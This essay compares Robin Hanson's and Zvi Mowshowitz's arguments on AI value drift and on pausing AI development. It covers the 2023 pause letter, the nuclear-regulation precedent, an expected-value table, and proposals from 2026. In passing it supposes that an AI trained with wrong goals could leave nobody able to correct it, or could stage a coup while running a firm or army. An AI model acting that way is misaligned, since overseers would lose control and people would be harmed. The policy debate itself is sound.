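On the evidence we have, fear of AI isn't really fear that our descendants will have different values. Every culture that anthropologists have studied consisted of people who get hungry, feel pain and raise slow-growing children. Differences between cultures show how much upbringing can change the values of such people, but they are weak evidence about a mind with none of those features. Katja Grace, who talked to Hanson a few days before Mowshowitz did, imagined a process that has no experiences and only makes a number in a ledger go up. In Lantz's account, Hanson answered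 that builders could cheaply add experience if customers wanted it. Grace doubted this would be cheap and thought buyers might prefer their machines without it.

Aaronson made a better point in favour of Hanson's view. He said that the values that matter in practice are those of the AIs people are likely to build, and that today's AIs learn from human writing. Hanson noted that values could still change as the AIs evolved. But he complained to Aaronson that worriers compare the strangest AIs of the far future with today's humans, when they should compare AIs and humans from the same period. Humans who can redesign their own bodies and brains might eventually drift very far from humans today.

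The two futures are therefore more alike than they first look, but they still differ in how much say we would have. Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept a change of 1 per cent per generation even if it adds up to something very different, partly because each generation gets to influence the next. At that rate, about 96 per cent of the original would remain after four generations, or a century. If training gave an AI the wrong goals, the AI might leave nobody able to correct it.

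### Hanson's own worry about drift

Hanson has since become worried about value drift himself, after falling birth rates led him to the subject. In 2024 he published an essay called "Beware Cultural Drift", which he discussed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. He says there that big changes in values typically come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners tell stories about why everybody should be happy with the result. He asks, "how much can we trust that?" He now thinks modern culture is drifting in directions that damage its own prospects. In a later post, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

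Hanson's estimate of the danger from AI changed little. In their July 2024 debate, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put Hanson's probability of doom at less than 1 per cent and his own at about 50 per cent. According to *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, Info-Tech Research Group's introduction to a more recent interview, Hanson still calls AIs our descendants and ranks the loss of our ability to evolve culturally above an AI takeover.

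These views are consistent because Hanson judges values by how well they help a culture survive and grow. In 2023 he told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. He now fears drift that makes a culture worse at surviving and growing, but an AI civilisation that outcompeted us would not have that fault. The new worry may even strengthen his case for AI, since thriving artificial descendants could carry on if human societies declined.

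However, it does weaken his diagnosis of other people. Hanson now sees a large, unchosen change in values, judges that it will lead to a bad outcome, and wants to steer it. Few would call that prejudice against the future. Mowshowitz was doing the same in 2023, but he judged the change by whether it would preserve what people care about.

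## Should AI development be slowed before the dangers are visible?

Slowing AI makes sense if the delay would cut the risk of disaster by more than it raised the chance of losing the technology for good. Hanson and Mowshowitz could both have accepted that test. Hanson thought an early delay would teach people very little about controlling AI and might well become permanent. Mowshowitz thought the risk was high enough to justify even a delay with serious drawbacks. Hanson's point about learning has weakened since 2023, because there are now powerful systems to learn from. But nobody has shown how to make sure a pause would end.

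### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

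Hanson opposed the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Mowshowitz reports in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) that Hanson voted no and remarked that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* Hanson described the letter as a demand for a moratorium on AI research progress. That description is too broad. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not other research or existing products. Hanson's remark about length was fairer, because six months is unlikely to be enough if nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe.

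Mowshowitz agreed that six months would do little by itself. He expected companies to keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train a better model half a year later than planned. He supported the letter because he thought companies that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when more was at stake. He also thought training was the best place to intervene, since it takes expensive equipment and rare expertise, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model.

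Mowshowitz also criticized the signatories for lumping job losses together with human extinction. They wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive, which he thought came close to a ban. He would instead have asked developers to be certain that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk, which is itself a very demanding standard.

### Can people learn to control AI before they have built it?

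Hanson's main argument for waiting predates ChatGPT. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that people should usually wait until a problem shows itself "in a substantial form" before trying to deal with it. He developed the point in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* in June 2022. Suppose a taxi firm hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will soon notice and replace it. Hanson admits that an AI running a whole firm or army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but he thinks we already have adequate ways of dealing with such coups.

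Hanson says that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing them in detail, so he sees little point in planning how to control AI long before anybody knows those details. He also argues that investing money now, instead of spending it, would pay for more analysis later. In March 2023 he added that someone in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons.

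The 2022 post was mainly about early research on control, but its argument extends easily to a pause. If research done in advance teaches us very little, there isn't much to gain from stopping development to make time for it.

The financial benefit of waiting depends on when AGI arrives. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a dollar grows to about 130 dollars in a century but only 1.28 dollars in five years. On Hanson's timescale of centuries, waiting looked worthwhile. Someone who expects AGI in five years gains little by saving the money, and some research takes years however much money is available.

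Hanson's comparison with 1500 was also less apt by 2023 than when he and Yudkowsky first argued, because researchers could now study a real system, GPT-4. If people learn to control AI from real systems, they have a reason to stop and study each one before building something much more capable. Some people favour a pause for roughly this reason, but only once AI reaches human level. They think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI would help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replies that a later pause looks harder to achieve than an immediate one. That is plausible, because a human-level AI would be worth a fortune to whoever had it.

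Reason (2023), an American libertarian magazine, praised OpenAI for proceeding by trial and error instead of relying on "one shot to get it right", and quoted Hanson in support. Trial and error works well for the taxi firm, which can replace its scheduler after one bad morning, but Mowshowitz objects that if the first serious error kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz discusses a gambling comparison made by the blogger Scott Alexander. The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of your money to bet when the odds are in your favour. If you have a 60 per cent chance of winning each coin toss at even money, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of what you have each time. If you stake everything each time, the chance that you have any money left after ten tosses is only 0.6 per cent, even though every bet was a good one on average. Alexander sees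 new technology in general as a series of excellent bets of moderate size. But with AI, Mowshowitz says, losing once means losing everything, including the chance to make more good bets. He would decline such a bet unless the future looked bleak without it.

Hanson's answer depends on his view of foom, Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden AI explosion. If thousands of ventures each run their own AIs, some can fail badly while the others survive and learn. In his 2022 post, Hanson was puzzled that many experts rejected foom but still thought early work on AI risk was urgent. But Mowshowitz's worry did not depend on foom, and a gradual loss of control could be just as hard to reverse.

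### Nuclear power and rules that outlive their purpose

Hanson thinks supporters of a pause assume it would only delay progress. He doubts this, because he has seen vague fears lead to regulation that mostly stopped promising technologies instead of slowing them. His main example is nuclear power, where he says rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have held back most of the potential for seventy years. Lantz paraphrases him as saying, in the conversation with Katja Grace, that we could be using ten times as much energy.

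Hanson also fears a different catastrophe. He told Grace that humanity might coordinate worldwide to avoid strange technologies, stay in the solar system for good and slowly decay. He would prefer a civilisation that spread across the galaxies, even if its members had values very unlike ours. In April 2023 Mowshowitz said that Hanson and other opponents of regulation were the real doomers, since they thought that listening to the public would destroy most of the value of the future. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Hanson himself cites a YouGov survey in which 69 per cent of Americans appeared to support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

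Mowshowitz shares the regret about nuclear power, and he has a very low opinion of regulators. He thinks the FDA, the American drug regulator, caused many deaths during the Covid pandemic, and he expects such agencies to do damage "systematically, universally and predictably". The open letter reminded him of the excessive burden of proof imposed by bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

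But the nuclear precedent applies only partly to AI. Even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world able to investigate it and build better reactors. Countries that gave up nuclear power could also burn coal and gas instead, so voters hardly noticed what they had lost. An advanced AI would have fewer substitutes and many more paying customers, and politicians would find it harder to forget about a ban on it.

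Nuclear power also survived. In 2026 a reader of Hanson's blog listed 94 working reactors in the United States and 63 in China. Hanson replied that the potential had been vastly larger. He is probably right, but then the example shows that fear can greatly reduce the use of a technology, not that it ends progress everywhere. Hanson gets more support from another reader, who pointed out that a country that blocks a technology can see from its neighbours what it is missing. Under a worldwide pause on AI, no country could provide that comparison, so an unnecessary pause might last longer than the rules on reactors have.

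### Is this Pascal's wager?

Hanson accused worriers of reasoning like Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. By similar reasoning, Hanson said, any tiny risk of extinction can justify large cuts in AI progress. Mowshowitz had already put this accusation on his list of bad arguments. He agreed that a tiny risk would not justify stopping, but he denied that the risk was tiny.

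Discussing Alexander's disagreement with Scott Aaronson, Mowshowitz said all three of them would want to hold off on AGI and improve the odds if the risk of ruin were 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, they would keep trying to reduce the risk but would ultimately go ahead, because the benefits were so large and stopping other people would have drawbacks of its own. Mowshowitz wrote that he would accept a 2 per cent risk "and also throw a party". Aaronson's 2 per cent was close to the lower threshold, while Mowshowitz and Alexander were at 20 per cent or more.

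Hanson put the probability of foom even lower, at "much less than one percent", in the closing part of his *Quillette* essay, which *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* reproduces. By his own account, Mowshowitz would favour speeding up AI development if he believed that this was the whole risk.

Surveys do not settle which of them is closer to the truth. Hanson cites a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. Mowshowitz cites a survey by Grace in which the median expert gave 5 to 10 per cent. The experts' figures mostly fall between Mowshowitz's two thresholds, where he gave no firm rule. He agreed with Aaronson that stopping also has risks, because AI might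 save humanity from some other disaster. He thought 2 per cent was a reasonable or even low estimate of that chance, but it is much too small to offset a 20 per cent risk.

### Who would enforce a pause?

Mowshowitz asked Hanson whether humanity could make time to study these questions and gain more control over future values. Hanson answered that nobody has ever run the world. He said that acting on what we learned would require some form of global governance, which we have little experience with and which "has enormous perils". In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz broadly agreed, but said he would accept those perils to avoid an AGI that destroyed everything good in the universe.

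This was a concession for someone with Mowshowitz's politics. He had written in March that many people who fear AI would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying to avoid a permanent, oppressive global government. He also conceded that government enforcement of a pause could be an "extreme dystopian" nightmare that locked in the current winners, and he had no idea how to prevent this. He thought the six-month pause avoided this problem because the few companies able to train such models could agree to it voluntarily. But the signatories had asked governments to step in if the companies refused, so the problem would have come up soon.

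In April, Mowshowitz found some encouragement. OpenAI announced that it was not yet training GPT-5, and China published draft rules that looked likely to cripple its own chatbots. He noted that the leading American company and the main foreign rival had each done something like pausing, for their own reasons, after many people had called a pause impossible. The lull did not last, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

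In May 2023 Hanson called it "way too early" for strong regulation, but he supported cheap precautions that would be useful in many situations. He wanted developers to be liable for harms connected with foom and to train AIs inside secure operating systems, and he repeated his idea of insurance against sudden mass unemployment. None of these would need a world government. Mowshowitz had criticised a different liability proposal in April because no insurer could pay out after an existential catastrophe. Liability would therefore make companies careful about small harms but do nothing about the largest one. The same objection applies to Hanson's version, unless courts can punish companies heavily for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of catastrophe.

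### One formula, two answers

A simple expected-value comparison, which neither man proposed, illustrates how the two could reason in the same way and still disagree. Let *p* be the risk of disaster if development goes ahead now, *q* the risk if it goes ahead after a delay, and *s* the chance that the delay never ends. A good future with AI counts as 1, and disaster and a permanent halt both count as 0.

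Going ahead is then worth 1 − *p*, and delaying is worth (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). Delay is better when the fall in risk, *p* − *q*, is greater than *s*(1 − *q*), which is roughly the chance that the delay becomes permanent.

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | *s* | Go ahead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Hanson's view | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.995 | 0.797 |
| Close to Mowshowitz's view | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.800 | 0.855 |
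| Mowshowitz's risks, Hanson's fear of a permanent halt | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.800 | 0.720 |

Only the values of *p* come from what the two men said, and the rest are invented. On Hanson's low estimate of the risk, a delay is a mistake if it has even a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming permanent. On Mowshowitz's estimate, the delay is worthwhile if that chance is below about 11 per cent. The third row shows that a high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify a pause. Mowshowitz's case also requires the delay to be temporary and to make AI considerably safer.

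Scoring a permanent halt at zero favours Hanson, who expects a civilisation that stops changing to decay. If such a world would be half as good as a successful AI future, delay in the third row is worth 0.82 and becomes the better choice. But if a pause led to a permanent tyranny, we might consider that worse than extinction. Scoring it at −1 would reduce the value of delay in the second row to 0.805, almost the same as going ahead.

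### The question in 2026

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking to slow AI development, which Hanson had thought premature. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the major Western labs asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. These people work with concrete systems every day, so they have the kind of knowledge Hanson said we should wait for.

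In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Agreed limits would reduce that risk if every lab kept to them.

Other proposals involve governments. In July a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a plan for a verified deal between the United States and China. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Hanson had counted on a transition of about that length to give developers time to notice problems. Kokotajlo's team wants a similar pace but no longer trusts it to happen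 without intervention. Rodriguez and Cox add that economic growth would still roughly double every year under the plan. Such a slowdown would be far from the stagnation Hanson fears, provided governments let development continue.

In 2026 Hanson was still arguing that people who set out to slow big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely, and he still wanted concrete reasons to treat AI as unusually dangerous. The OpenAI proposal partly addresses his worry, because developers would know in advance what they had to show before continuing. But whoever judged the safeguards could set a standard that no system would ever meet. Mowshowitz disliked the 2023 open letter for the same reason.
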